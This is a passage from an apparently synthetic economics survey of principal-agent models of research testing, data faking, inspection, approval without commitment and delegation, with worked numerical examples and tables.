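| Company, and regulator with probability 67% | 0.2 | 91% | 88% | 90% |
| Company and regulator | 0.3 | 86% | 100% | 92% |

When the conflict of interest is large, the regulator gains from letting the company test in private. Privacy leads the company to run extra tests, which change her decision only when they prove the product unsafe, and then both sides want to withdraw it. When the conflict is small, she loses from privacy. A company with a threshold of 0.3 would test until the deadline even if its results were public, so privacy only lets it hide two years of discouraging results.

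Herresthal finds that the regulator does best with partial transparency if the conflict is large. In the example, the regulator should see the company's findings with a probability of 67%, the highest at which the company will still continue testing.

The same reasoning applies to academic publishing. If researchers have to document every experiment, a researcher with one supportive result may avoid a second experiment that could weaken his paper. If he could keep the second experiment private, he might run it and drop the paper if the result clearly refuted his hypothesis.

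Privacy helps here because the company doesn't want to sell a product that it knows to be unsafe. The agent with 14 secret tests wants a success whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the regulator would gain nothing from privacy if the company were like him. Herresthal's model also has another equilibrium, in which the regulator withdraws the product if the company discloses nothing, and both sides do exactly as well as with public tests.

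### Rewards that allow for strategic stopping

A principal can also let the agent stop whenever he likes, and can set the rewards so that the agent can't profit from a false hypothesis. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends a contract that Bates and colleagues designed for a single dataset. The agent pays an entry cost C, collects data for as long as he wants and receives a reward that depends on the evidence.

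The contract measures evidence with an e-process, a running score that is never negative. If the hypothesis is false, the expected score when the agent stops is at most 1, even if he uses the data to decide when to stop. Ordinary significance tests don't have this protection. An agent who tests at the 5% level after every observation and stops at the first significant result gets false positives far more than 5% of the time.

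For example, suppose researchers compare a new drug with the standard treatment in pairs of patients, and a worthless drug wins half the comparisons. The score starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 1.4, and each loss multiplies it by 0.6. For a worthless drug, the average multiplier is 1, so no stopping rule can raise the expected score above 1. For a drug that wins 70% of the time, the average multiplier is 1.16, and the expected score after 20 pairs is about 19.5.

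If the agent pays C to enter and the principal pays him C times the final score, he can't expect to profit from a worthless drug. Chugg and colleagues prove that when the principal pays once at the end, a contract rules out such expected profits only if the reward divided by C is an e-process. She doesn't need to know how patient the agent is or what he plans to do.

Paying in instalments is harder because the score can fall after she has paid, but she can make each payment when the score first reaches a set milestone. The score for a false hypothesis has at most a 1/x chance of reaching x, so a payment of r at that milestone costs her at most r/x on average. One schedule that Chugg and colleagues simulate pays 1.6C at a score of 2, another 0.4C at 4 and another 0.8C at 8. The expected payments to an agent with a worthless drug are then at most 0.8C, 0.1C and 0.1C, which add up to C, his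 entry cost.

The agent chooses the multipliers, within limits, before each observation. In simulations with a 70% success rate, a patient agent who always used 1.4 and 0.6 earned at least 98% of what the best strategy would have earned. When each further observation reduced the value of later payments by 10%, and most of the reward came at the last milestone, an agent using the same multipliers earned only 63%.

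The guarantee requires genuine data. An agent who invented 20 wins in a row would raise the score to about 837. He could also defeat the contract by running many trials in private and entering only the best one, so he has to pay before he collects the data and then report all of it. Limited liability would rule out the entry cost. The contract doesn't address shirking the way Klein's does, because once the agent has entered, he can collect as much data as he likes at no further cost.

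### How often to inspect

The number of scientists who invent data is hard to estimate. Häfner and Taylor (2018), in *Contracting for Research*, cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Fanelli of surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct. Up to 33.7% admitted to behaviour that distorts scientific knowledge. Fanelli calls the meta-analysis's estimate of misconduct conservative, since people may not answer such sensitive questions honestly. But the 33.7% covers more than fabrication, since scientists can distort knowledge without inventing data. The difference matters to a principal deciding what to check, because looking at the raw data may reveal that the agent invented a result, but not that he left out a dozen failed tests.

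How often does she have to check? Suppose that a fake earns the agent G if the principal misses it and costs him F if she detects it. If she inspects a share q of his results and always recognizes a fake, he expects to gain

(1 − q)·G − q·F

from faking. This is zero or less if q is at least G/(G + F). With G = 5 and F = 15, she has to inspect 25% of the results.

If an inspection reveals only half of all fakes, she has to inspect 50% of results. If it reveals fewer than a quarter, she can't deter faking even by inspecting everything. Limited liability also makes deterrence harder, because it caps F at what the agent would lose if she ended the relationship. If continuing the relationship is worth only 1 to him, she has to inspect 83% of his results.

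Inspection can also make an unreliable agent's advice useful. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) study an agent who knows the value of every option but may lie about it. If only one option in a hundred is any good, the principal could need many expensive inspections to find it herself, but she can instead ask the agent to name one and inspect only that. If inspections are very expensive, she may do better by choosing an option blindly. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that either approach alone can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible scheme. If advice is free, using the better of the two approaches for the situation gets her at least a third of the best scheme's value.

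The 25% rule assumes that the principal will keep to it. If the rule works, the agent never fakes results, so every inspection costs money and finds nothing. A principal who can't commit to the rule would therefore stop inspecting, and the agent would then start faking results.

Suppose an inspection costs the principal 1, catching a fake saves her 10, and she accepts whatever she doesn't inspect. She will inspect only if at least 10% of the results are fake. In equilibrium, the agent fakes 10% of his results and she inspects 25% of them, so neither can gain by changing. A harsher penalty would let her inspect less often but would not reduce faking in this equilibrium, because the amount of faking depends on the cost of inspecting and the loss she avoids by catching a fake.

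### Reputation in place of a promise

In a long relationship, the principal's reputation can partly replace a binding promise to inspect. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov 2025, Toulouse School of Economics working paper) models an agent who can deceive the principal in every period. Everyone sees whether the principal inspects, but only the agent knows what he did unless she inspects. She thinks he may be someone who never deceives, and he thinks she may be someone who always inspects.

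Once the principal skips an inspection, the agent knows that she doesn't always inspect. She therefore has a reason to inspect even when she doesn't expect to find anything, because this keeps him unsure whether she always inspects.

If she detects a deception, she ends the relationship. The agent keeps his gain G from that period, so the only deterrent is the loss of future business. From the agent's payoffs in the model, he is indifferent between honesty and deception when

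G = δ·q·V,

where q is the chance of an inspection, V is what the relationship is worth to him after he passes one, and δ is the weight he gives to the next period. With G = 5, δ = 0.9 and V = 20, she has to inspect 28% of the time. If the relationship is worth 40 to him, 14% is enough.

Lukyanov finds that inspections become rarer as the agent builds a reputation for honesty, because the principal has less reason to expect deception and the agent has more to lose, since V rises with his reputation. More patience also reduces the inspections needed, while a larger temptation to deceive increases them. The model predicts that relationships tend to end in clusters after bursts of inspections. Such a cluster would not show that deception had become more common, since inspections uncover deceptions that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

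A temporary punishment can deter an agent from deceiving the principal as effectively as dismissal does, if it reduces his future payoff enough.

### Why better auditing can lead to worse tests

Alonso and Câmara (2023), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, show that inspecting everything can be a mistake, even when inspections are free, if the agent also designs the test. In their model, a manager wants his firm to adopt his innovation whether or not it is any good. He designs a test, sees the result in private and reports it to an executive, perhaps falsely. The executive, unlike the investor in Bolton and colleagues' model, knows exactly how he designed the test.

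Suppose the innovation is good with probability 0.25, and the executive wants to adopt it only if that probability is at least 0.75. If she audits every report, the manager can't lie about the result, so he makes the test lenient. Good innovations always pass, and so does one bad innovation in nine. A pass raises the probability to exactly 0.75, so the executive adopts the innovation, but she is no better off than if she had never seen the test.

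If the manager audits less often, she has reason to doubt a reported pass that she hasn't audited. She can overcome this doubt only by using a more informative test. Some false reports get through, but she learns more from the test itself.

The executive can also influence how easy it is to falsify a result, for example through access controls on the data. Alonso and Câmara show that her best policy combines imperfect controls with imperfect audits. In the example, her controls should leave one failed test in nine open to falsification, and she should audit 80% of the reports. In general, the best audit rate is 1/(2 − x), where x is the probability she requires for adoption.

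The manager then chooses a fully accurate test and reports one failure in nine as a pass. The executive adopts the innovation after every reported pass, unless an audit exposes a lie. This policy gives her 80% of the value of perfect information, whereas perfect auditing gives her none.

If she audited more than 80% of the reports, the manager would switch from the informative test back to the lenient one. At 80%, he has a 26.7% chance of getting his innovation adopted with either test. With the lenient test, she would reject every pass that she hadn't audited, because some would be false. More frequent audits would therefore make that test more attractive to him.

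If she can't change how easy falsification is, she may have to audit much less. When the manager's cost of lying is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full value of adoption, the best audit rate in the example is about 39%. For a more promising innovation, which she would adopt at a probability of 0.375, the best rate is 57%.

This policy also requires commitment, because once the manager has designed an informative test, the executive would like to audit every report. If the manager expects this, he will choose the lenient test from the start. In the inspection game, by contrast, the principal was tempted to inspect too little.

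One solution Alonso and Câmara propose is to use two sets of auditors. In the example, an internal team would correct eight out of nine false reports without telling the executive which ones, and an external team would then audit 80% of all reports. If the internal team told the executive what it had found, the manager would go back to the lenient test.

The executive can also benefit from having someone else design the test, even someone as biased as the manager. A manager who also designs the test avoids informative tests partly because they fail more often and he, unlike a separate designer, bears the cost of lying about the failures. Under the best policy, however, using a separate designer makes no difference, because lying either costs nothing or costs too much to be worthwhile.

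If someone unbiased could design the test, the executive should audit everything. Alonso and Câmara doubt that firms can usually find such a person, because people outside the business unit often lack the knowledge to design a useful test. With more than two options, less auditing can lead to a less informative test, unless the executive rules out some options in advance.

### Paying for research without rewarding exaggeration

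In Alonso and Câmara's model, measures against misreporting weaken the motive to run informative tests. Häfner and Taylor describe the reverse conflict, in which paying the agent to do the research gives him a reason to misreport it. Their agent receives money for a study and can secretly keep the money. If he does the study, he alone learns whether the finding is positive or negative and how strong it is. The principal then decides how much to invest in the project.

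Good projects sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes succeed, so the principal never learns for certain whether the agent was right. To get him to do the study, she promises a reward if he reports a positive finding and the project succeeds, or if he reports a negative finding and it fails. He has no other interest in what she does, but the reward gives him a reason to exaggerate. The stronger the positive finding he reports, the more she invests, and a larger investment is more likely to succeed. Exaggerating a negative finding makes her invest less, which makes failure more likely.

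Suppose the agent receives a reward of 10 if the project succeeds. After a weak positive finding, the project succeeds 40% of the time with the investment that finding justifies and 60% of the time with a large one. If the agent exaggerates the finding to get the large investment, his expected reward rises from 4 to 6. To keep him honest, the principal has to pay him an extra 2 for reporting a weak finding, whether or not the project succeeds. In the optimal contract, these fixed payments fall as the reported strength rises and reach zero for the strongest finding he can report. They are in addition to what she already pays him to do the study.

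She can save money by investing the same amount after every positive finding above a certain strength, and by treating all very negative findings alike too. In the example, if she limits her investment so that a weak project would succeed at most 55% of the time, the fixed payment for a weak finding falls from 2 to 1.5. Lowering the limit slightly reduces the fixed payments for all weaker findings, while the loss from investing slightly too little after a very strong one is negligible at first. Häfner and Taylor therefore find that she always gains by setting some limit, even though she then pays for information that she has promised not to use.

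## Faking and approval when the principal cannot commit

Most of the remedies so far depend on a promise the principal would later like to break. Klein's principal pays for repeat successes that are worthless to her, and Häfner and Taylor's principal ignores information she has paid for. A journal editor or a licensing office often can't make such promises. They look at finished work and do whatever seems best then, and the agent takes this into account when he decides whether to fake.

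### When a submission proves nothing

Suppose every agent is strategic, meaning that he fakes whenever he gains from it. Faking is free, and the principal can't tell a fake from a real project. An agent who has done no work then gains as much from a submission as one who has worked.

If the principal approved everything, all agents would submit fakes on the first day, before anyone could have finished a real project, so she would do better to reject them. Announcing that she will approve only from a later date doesn't help, because everyone still without a project would fake on that date, and they would far outnumber the few who finished at that moment. She therefore rejects every submission.

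Economists call this kind of free, unverifiable submission cheap talk. Even when the agent's words are uninformative, the principal can still learn from his timing, because an impatient agent loses by waiting. In *Delegated Learning and Non-Credible Communication* (McCrory and Pourbabaee, 2020), for example, the principal can't believe what the agent says and has to rely on when the agent chooses to stop learning.

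### Ethical and strategic agents

Trust becomes possible if some agents are honest. In *Make it 'til you fake it*, Boleslavsky and Taylor (2024) study a principal who does not know which of two types of agent she faces. The ethical type submits only real projects, while the strategic type can also produce a fake. A real project takes an uncertain amount of time, whereas a fake is instant but has a cost. The principal wants to approve real projects and reject fakes. Boleslavsky and Taylor show that the only equilibrium starts with a "phase of doubt", in which the strategic agent fakes at random and the principal approves at random.

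A simple version of this set-up, with illustrative payoffs that are not from the article, shows why. Both types of agent finish real projects at a rate of λ = 1 a year, and everyone knows the project is feasible. An agent submits a real project as soon as he finishes it, and the first submission ends the game. Approval is worth B = 10 to him, and faking lowers his payoff by c = 1. The principal gains g = 10 from approving a real project, loses ℓ = 10 from approving a fake and gets nothing from a rejection. The principal and the agent both discount the future at r = 25% a year, and half of all agents are ethical.

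If the principal approved everything, a strategic agent who waited for a real project would expect a payoff of 10·λ/(λ + r) = 8, while faking immediately would give him 9. He would fake only to get his reward sooner. In *Waiting For Fake News*, Boleslavsky (2023) also identifies impatience as the reason for cheating in the model developed with Taylor.

### Why both sides act at random

The principal can't approve every submission, since all strategic agents would then fake on the first day. She can't reject every submission either, because no agent would then bother to fake, and she would be rejecting only real submissions. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) compares people who pretend to be something they are not with poker players who bluff. Opponents will call a player who always bluffs, but they have no reason to call one who never does.

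Each side therefore has to leave the other indifferent. Let z_t be the share of strategic agents among those who have submitted nothing by time t, and let f_t be the rate at which they fake. Among all silent agents, real projects arrive at rate λ and fakes at rate z_t·f_t. The principal is indifferent between approving and rejecting a submission if

λ·g = z_t·f_t·ℓ.

At the start of the example, z_t is 0.5, so strategic agents must fake at a rate of 2 a year. Fakes and real projects then each arrive at a rate of 1 a year, so each submission has an even chance of being real.

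The strategic agent's condition determines the principal's approval probability a_t. If he fakes now, he expects a_t·B − c. If he waits a little longer, he puts off that payoff, which costs him r·(a_t·B − c) a year. He gains in two ways by waiting. He may finish a real project, which saves him the cost of the fake, and the chance of approval may rise. He is indifferent if

r·(a_t·B − c) = λ·c + B·(da_t/dt).

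If fakes were free, the chance of approval would have to grow at exactly the discount rate. With a cost, it can grow more slowly, because the agent has another reason to wait. If the doubt ends at time T, when she starts to approve everything, the solution is

a_t = A + (1 − A)·e^(−r(T−t)), where A = (1 + λ/r)·c/B.

In the example, A is 0.5. The principal approves 92% of submissions at the start, even though half of them are fake. She needs to reject only a few because the agent gains only time by faking.

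### How silence builds trust

Strategic agents drop out of the silent group faster than ethical ones, because they submit fakes as well as real projects. An agent who has been silent for longer is therefore more likely to be ethical. By Bayes' rule, the ethical share 1 − z_t grows at the rate z_t·f_t, which the principal's condition fixes at λ·g/ℓ. It reaches 100% at

T = (ℓ/(λ·g))·ln(1/(1 − z_0)),

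which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 years in the example.

| Years of silence | Ethical share of silent agents | Rate at which strategic agents fake, per year | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 2.8 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 82% | 5.7 | 98% |
| 0.69 | 100% | none left | 100% |

The remaining strategic agents fake at an increasing rate because fewer of them are left to keep the principal in doubt. By 0.69 years, every strategic agent has submitted either a real project or a fake. The principal then knows that any agent who has not submitted is ethical, and she approves whatever that agent submits. If a strategic agent were left then, he would fake immediately.

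### Why only late submissions help the principal

In Boleslavsky and Taylor's equilibrium, only submissions that arrive after the phase of doubt benefit the principal. During that phase, she is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so on average she gains nothing from an approval. In the example, 37.5% of all agents submit a real project during the phase and another 37.5% submit a fake. She approves about 95% of the fakes, and her losses on these cancel her gains on the real projects.

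The principal's entire profit comes from the 25% of agents who are ethical and slow. This profit is worth 1.68 at the start, compared with 8 if nobody could fake results. Although only half of the agents are strategic, she loses almost four fifths of the value because fakes also eliminate her gains from honest agents who finish early.

The principal would do just as well by rejecting everything until the doubt ended. But if agents expected that, the strategic ones would no longer submit fakes early on, so every early submission would be real and she would want to approve them all.

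### What changes the amount of fraud

The share of ethical agents matters more than proportionally:

| Ethical agents at the start | Length of the phase of doubt (years) | Chance of approval at the start | Agents who fake | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 99% | 10% | 6.31 |
| 75% | 0.29 | 97% | 22% | 4.19 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 92% | 38% | 1.68 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 85% | 47% | 0.35 |
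| 10% | 2.30 | 78% | 50% | 0.04 |

When there are fewer ethical agents, the doubt lasts longer, and fewer of those agents are still silent when it ends. In this version, the principal's profit is proportional to the share of ethical agents raised to the power 1 + (ℓ/g)·(1 + r/λ). This exponent is 2.25 in the example.

Raising the cost of faking does not change the amount of fraud until the cost is high enough to stop it altogether. The cost appears only in the agent's condition, so it changes how often the principal approves but not how often the agent fakes. If faking were free, the initial chance of approval would fall from 92% to 84%, and at a cost of 1.9 it would rise to 99%. In all three cases, 37.5% of agents fake and the principal makes 1.68. Once the cost exceeds r·B/(λ + r) = 2, the agent does better by waiting than by faking, even if approval is certain, so nobody fakes and the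 principal's profit jumps to 8. A measure that makes faking somewhat harder could therefore have no effect on fraud even when a slightly stronger one would end it. Honest agents still gain from a partial increase, because the principal rejects fewer of their projects.

A larger loss from approving a fake reduces fraud but doesn't help the principal. If she lost 20 instead of 10 when she approved a fake, strategic agents would initially fake at a rate of 1 a year, and the share of agents who fake would fall from 38% to 29%. But the period of doubt would last twice as long, and her profit would fall to 0.71.

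The threshold of 2 falls towards zero as r does, so a very patient agent wouldn't fake even if the cost of faking were small.

### When the project itself may be impossible

In Klein's model, silence lowers confidence in the hypothesis. In the example above, it raises confidence in the agent but doesn't change beliefs about the project, because everyone knows that a real project will eventually arrive. Research usually involves doubt about both the hypothesis and the agent.

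Suppose the hypothesis is true with probability p_0 = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, and real projects are possible only if it is. As the parties grow more pessimistic, real projects become less likely, so it takes fewer fakes to keep the principal indifferent. Strategic agents then leave the silent group more slowly and trust takes longer to build. With half of the agents ethical, the phase of doubt ends when

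1 − p_0 + p_0·e^(−λT) = 0.5,

which takes 1.79 years instead of 0.69. By then, the belief in the hypothesis has fallen to 0.2. The chance that the principal ever receives a project she can trust drops from 25% to 5%. If fewer than 40% of agents were ethical at the start, the doubt would never end, because the real projects would dry up before the strategic agents had all submitted something.

### When the agent fakes to prevent a rejection

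Boleslavsky's own model changes the agent's motive. A prosecutor has to decide whether to charge a suspect, and a police officer who thinks the suspect is probably guilty may fabricate evidence before the prosecutor drops the case. In the model, a principal can take a safe action at any time or wait for news about a risky one. Real news shows for certain whether the risky action is good. A manipulative agent can freely invent good news at any moment, while a normal agent can't. Neither type knows more than the principal about the risky action, and both would want the better action if they knew which it was. But the agent gets less than the principal from the safe action, so without news the principal prefers the safe action and the agent prefers the risky one.

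If the principal waited until her preferred deadline and then took the safe action, a manipulative agent would fake a result just before it. She would anticipate this and ignore news that arrived then, so he would have to fake earlier, which would give her a reason to stop earlier too. This unravelling leads to an equilibrium with a soft deadline and a hard one. Before the soft deadline, nobody fakes and the principal waits. Between the two deadlines, the agent fakes at random and the principal gives up at random, and she stops for good at the hard deadline if she has not already done so.

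The distortions therefore come late, whereas they come early in the model with Taylor. The principal also responds differently, acting on all good news and randomizing only over how long to wait.

She can do this because a fake does less harm here. Suppose the safe action is worth 6 to her, the risky one is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and she discounts at 10% a year. Suppose also that real news currently arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year and half of it is good. Each piece of real good news raises her payoff by 4, for an average gain of 1 a year, while waiting reduces it by 0.6 a year. A fake reduces her payoff by only 1, because she then takes a gamble worth 5 on average instead of a sure 6. She is indifferent between waiting and stopping when fakes arrive at a rate of 0.4 a year. More than 60% of good news is then fake, but the risky action still has a 69% chance of being good after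 such news, above the 60% she needs to choose it.

As real news becomes less frequent, fewer fakes are enough to make the principal indifferent, and at the hard deadline even real news is too rare to justify waiting. On average, each side does as well as if the search had ended at the soft deadline and that side had then chosen the action it prefers. The soft deadline comes earlier when a larger share of agents are manipulative.

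### How far uniqueness depends on the assumptions

Boleslavsky and Taylor find a unique equilibrium, so their model gives definite predictions about fraud. A unique equilibrium is unusual in a game where each side's best action depends on what it expects of the other. Boleslavsky's own model has one only if manipulative agents are not too common. Above a certain share, the honest early phase disappears and there are several equilibria, in all of which the principal gains nothing from waiting for news. Boleslavsky also points to work by Che, Kim and Mierendorff in which the principal can see how the agent shapes the information, and many different expectations can be self-fulfilling.

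In the simple version, having either ethical agents or a cost of faking rules out an equilibrium in which the principal rejects everything. If all agents are strategic but a fake costs 1, she approves half of all submissions forever, and fakes arrive as often as real projects. She approves some real projects but makes no profit, because she always remains unsure whether a submission is real.

The assumption that agents submit their projects as soon as they finish them matters more. Suppose agents could hold on to finished projects, and the principal assumed that any submission before 1.7 years was fake. Everyone would then wait until that date. By then, 82% of all agents would have a real project and 9% would submit a fake, so the principal would want to approve. Her expected profit would be 5.2 instead of 1.68, without anyone having to commit to anything.

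The weak point is the principal's belief about early submissions. An agent with a finished project gains more from submitting early than one who would first have to pay to fake one, so a sensible principal might conclude that an early submission was real. If she then approved it, strategic agents would start faking early again. A grant agency with a fixed closing date avoids the problem because nobody can submit early.

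Another strong assumption is that the agent submits only once. *Reputation in relational contracting* (2022) studies a repeated version in which the agent decides whether to publish each project and the public later learns whether it succeeded.

Fakes are also often less convincing than real work. Clausen studies contracts for agents who can counterfeit good news, such as fake clicks on advertisements. The principal pays less for news that looks more suspicious, and deterring fraud costs more when counterfeit news is harder to tell from real news. A principal who cannot use payments could still consider how suspicious a submission looks when deciding whether to approve it.

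### What commitment would add

Boleslavsky and Taylor examine three ways to improve the principal's position. With full commitment, she gets the strategic agent to fake at one set time and promises to approve what he submits then. She also promises to reject some earlier submissions, even though she knows they are real.

The two promises work together. In the example, the best date is about 2.3 years. A strategic agent is willing to wait until then to fake if he knows that his fake will succeed on that date and is less likely to succeed earlier. The principal approves 78% of submissions at the start and gradually more as the date approaches. While they wait, most strategic agents finish real projects. Only 5% of all agents fake, compared with 38% without commitment, and the principal's profit rises to 6.25. She will be tempted to break both promises, because before the date she will want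 to approve everything, and when it arrives she will want to reject the sudden crowd of submissions, which are almost certainly fake.

Boleslavsky finds a similar benefit in his model. If manipulative agents are rare enough, the principal gains by promising to act on any good news until her preferred deadline, as if fakes did not exist. The manipulative agent then waits until the deadline to fake, which leaves more time for real news.

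Another remedy is to hand the decision to a proxy who is more cautious than the principal. A proxy who loses more from a wrong approval is indifferent between approving and rejecting only when fakes are rarer, so the principal gains on average from each submission the proxy approves. If the proxy in the example loses 20 from a wrong approval, the principal's profit rises from 1.68 to 3.04. If the proxy loses 60, it rises to 4.21. Beyond roughly that level of caution, the principal loses more from additional rejections and delays than she gains from fewer fakes. The principal must be unable to overrule the proxy, so this remedy also requires some commitment, though only when she appoints the proxy.

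The third remedy is to test a submission before deciding on it. Suppose a test costs 2 and always exposes a fake. As in the inspection game, the principal tests only if fakes are common enough to justify the cost, which here means at least 20% of submissions. Testing fewer than 10% of submissions is enough to keep strategic agents from raising the share of fakes above 20%. Unlike random rejection, a test doesn't hurt agents whose projects are real.

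| Principal's position in the example | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Approves or rejects without help | 1.68 |
| Appoints a proxy who loses 60 from a wrong approval | 4.21 |
| Can test submissions at a cost of 2 | 5.05 |
| Commits to the best date | 6.25 |
| Faces agents who cannot fake | 8.00 |

In the example, the principal tests less often as her trust grows. Boleslavsky and Taylor find that the probability of a test can also rise before it falls. A principal who starts out testing few submissions may therefore be right to test more for a while, even though the agent's silence is making her more confident in him.

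Other models support the idea that a principal who can commit should sometimes accept poor work. Libgober and Li (2026) study a principal who can't pay the agent but can verify projects at a cost. If that cost is low and the horizon is long, her best mechanism is to select on quality at first and accept a project of any quality at the deadline. *Test Design Under Undetectable Falsification*, a ZEW research seminar abstract, describes a test that good types always pass and bad types sometimes pass. An optimal test of this kind gives the principal at least half of what she would get with full information, even though she can never detect the falsification.

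The principal does not always lose so much by being unable to commit. In *The Art of Waiting* (Mallick and Teoman, 2023), an agent privately knows which projects are available and proposes one, which the principal can only accept or reject. The agent holds back projects that the principal would like, hoping to get his own favourite approved, but the principal can still do as well as if he could commit. This agent deceives by staying silent, whereas in Boleslavsky and Taylor's model the silent agents turn out to be trustworthy.

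The agent's ability to commit can also matter. Shahanaghi (2022) models news firms that can publish a story before confirming it, and shows that a lack of commitment leads to avoidable errors even when a firm has no competitor to beat.

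## When to let the agent decide

A principal who cannot pay the agent can still choose how much of the decision to leave to him. If she asks for a report and decides herself, he will slant the report towards the outcome he prefers. Handing him the decision removes his reason to lie, but he will then use what he knows for his own ends.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares letting the agent decide with asking him for a report. Suppose the agent knows the right size for an investment, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and he wants to invest 10 more than that. The principal's loss is the square of the error. If she lets him decide, every investment is 10 too large and her loss is 100. If she asks for a report, she can't trust an exact figure, because he would exaggerate it. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the right size is above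 or below 30. She then invests 65 or 15, and her average loss is 308.

If the agent wanted to invest 27 too much, the principal couldn't believe any report from him. She would lose 833 on average by choosing 50 herself and 729 by letting him decide. If he wanted to invest 30 too much, she would lose 900 by letting him decide, so she would do better to choose 50 herself. More generally, Dessein finds that the principal should let the agent decide when his bias is small compared with her uncertainty.

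In Dessein's model the agent already has the information, while *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers an agent who has to search for it. Formal authority is the principal's right to decide, but whoever has the information holds the real authority. If she keeps the right to decide and finds her own preferred option half of the time, she will overrule the agent half of the time, which halves the return on his search. Handing over the decision makes him search harder, but she then has to accept his choice when they disagree. She can also keep the right to decide and take on so many other tasks that she rarely has time to overrule him.

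### Why good news has to wait

When an investigation takes time, the principal also has to decide how quickly to act on what the agent tells her. In *Delegating learning*, Escobar and Zhang (2021) study an agent who wants to invest sooner than the principal does. Until she invests, he may receive news that proves the project good or bad. Good projects produce news at a rate of λ_G a year and bad ones at a lower rate of λ_B, so a lack of news makes the project look worse. Only the agent sees the news, and his reports are cheap talk, so he can claim good news whenever he likes. Learning takes him no effort, so he has no reason to shirk. The principal can commit to an investment date for each report he might make.

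Suppose the project is good with probability 0.6, λ_G is 1, λ_B is 0.5, and both parties discount at 25% a year. The principal gains 15 from a good investment and loses 10 from a bad one, while the agent gains 10 or loses 1. The principal expects 5.0 from investing immediately and 7.2 from waiting for good news. The agent expects 5.6 from investing immediately and 4.8 from waiting, because he has little to lose from a bad project.

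If she invested as soon as he reported good news, he would report it on the first day. She would get 5.0, the same as if she had let him decide. Making him wait a fixed time after each report wouldn't help, because he would still report good news on the first day to start the wait.

The delay therefore has to shrink over time. Let τ(t) be the date on which she invests if he reports good news at time t. An agent who has heard nothing can lie now, or he can wait a moment and lie then. If he waits, he may learn that the project is bad and avoid a loss of 1, but he also puts off an investment that he expects to be profitable. If W is his gain from a good project and p_t his current belief, he is indifferent when

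(1 − p_t)·λ_B = r·τ′(t)·(p_t·W − (1 − p_t)).

The left-hand side is the benefit of learning for a little longer, and the right-hand side is its cost. In the example, τ′ is 1/7 at the start, so an agent who waits a week before claiming good news delays the investment by only a day. Escobar and Zhang show that the best schedule keeps him exactly indifferent between lying and telling the truth until their interests coincide:

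| Good news arrives after (years) | Principal invests after (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.20 or more | immediately | 0 |

After 2.20 years of silence, the agent's belief has fallen to one third, and he no longer wants to invest without good news. The principal can then let him decide. An agent with genuine good news never gains by holding it back, because a later report always means a later investment.

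The principal could run this scheme without asking for reports. At time t, she would let the agent commit to investing on any date from τ(t) onwards, so he would have more freedom to act quickly as time went on.

### Learning more or acting sooner

In the example, the principal expects to gain 5.66. She never invests in a bad project, but she has to delay many good ones. The delays get longer as the agent's gain from a good project rises, because a longer silence is then needed to make him cautious. If he gained 20 instead of 10, good news on the first day would lead to an investment only after 2.8 years. Her expected payoff would be 4.29, less than she would get by investing immediately.

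She can do better by setting a deadline at which she invests unless the agent has reported bad news. She then no longer has to keep him learning after the deadline, so she can respond faster to good news before it. The disadvantage is that she will sometimes invest in a bad project. In the example, her best contracts are:

| Agent's gain from a good project | Deadline | Investment date if good news arrives on the first day | Bad projects that she funds | Principal's expected payoff |
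|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0.49 years | none | 6.90 |
| 10 | none | 1.58 years | none | 5.66 |
| 20 | 0.67 years | 0.61 years | 72% | 5.22 |

With the keenest agent, good news on the first day brings the investment forward by only about three weeks. The principal gains mainly from his reports of bad news, which she can believe because he doesn't want to invest in a project he knows is bad.

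Escobar and Zhang prove that the principal always does best either by setting a deadline or by waiting for good news and ending the delay once her interests and the agent's coincide. A deadline is better when the agent's gain from a good project is large relative to his loss from a bad one, or when the same ratio is high enough for the principal. If bad projects produce news at least as fast as good ones, a lack of news is no longer discouraging, so she always sets a deadline.

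Escobar and Zhang suggest that the US drug regulator should review drugs slowly, because approving a harmful one does so much damage. A company board should set a short deadline for an acquisition if the manager's career depends on the deal. The model only partly fits the regulator, because the regulator can check many trial results itself. Escobar and Zhang apply the model to whatever the regulator can't verify.

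Money would help only if the principal could also charge the agent. Under limited liability, a reward for good news would make a false report even more attractive. Threatening to cancel some projects at random could replace the delays, but it would not do better than the best contract without randomness.

The scheme requires strong commitment from the principal. When the agent reports good news, both parties know they should invest immediately, yet she has to wait. She must also hold him to his report. If he could claim good news, keep learning and withdraw the claim before she invested, a lie would be much less risky. She would then have to invest on the same date no matter how early the good news arrived, which would leave her worse off.

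### An agent who starts out with better information

Nobody has to delay good news if both parties can see it. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016), the principal observes the agent's work and every success, so the agent can't shirk unnoticed or fake results. He can still mislead her about his initial belief about whether the project is good. He also values successes more than she does, so he wants to continue for longer. If she asked him for that belief, a pessimistic agent would claim to be optimistic to get more time.

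Suppose that a good project produces successes at a rate of 1 a year, each worth 6 to the principal and 8 to the agent. Both give up 2 a year while the agent works on it, and both discount at 25% a year. The principal wants to stop when the belief that the project is good falls to 0.091, and the agent wants to stop at 0.063. Both are willing to continue at such low beliefs because a first success would prove the project good and lead to many more. Without a success, the agent always wants to work about five months longer than the principal would want him to if she knew his initial belief.

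Guo shows that, under a condition on the distribution of initial beliefs, the principal should set a deadline and leave the agent free until then. The condition fails if the density of these beliefs falls too steeply among the more pessimistic agents. Suppose she thinks that his initial belief is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The condition then holds, and her best deadline is 3.20 years:

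| Agent's initial belief | When he would stop (years) | When she would want him to stop (years) | When he stops under the rule (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 1.46 | 1.86 |
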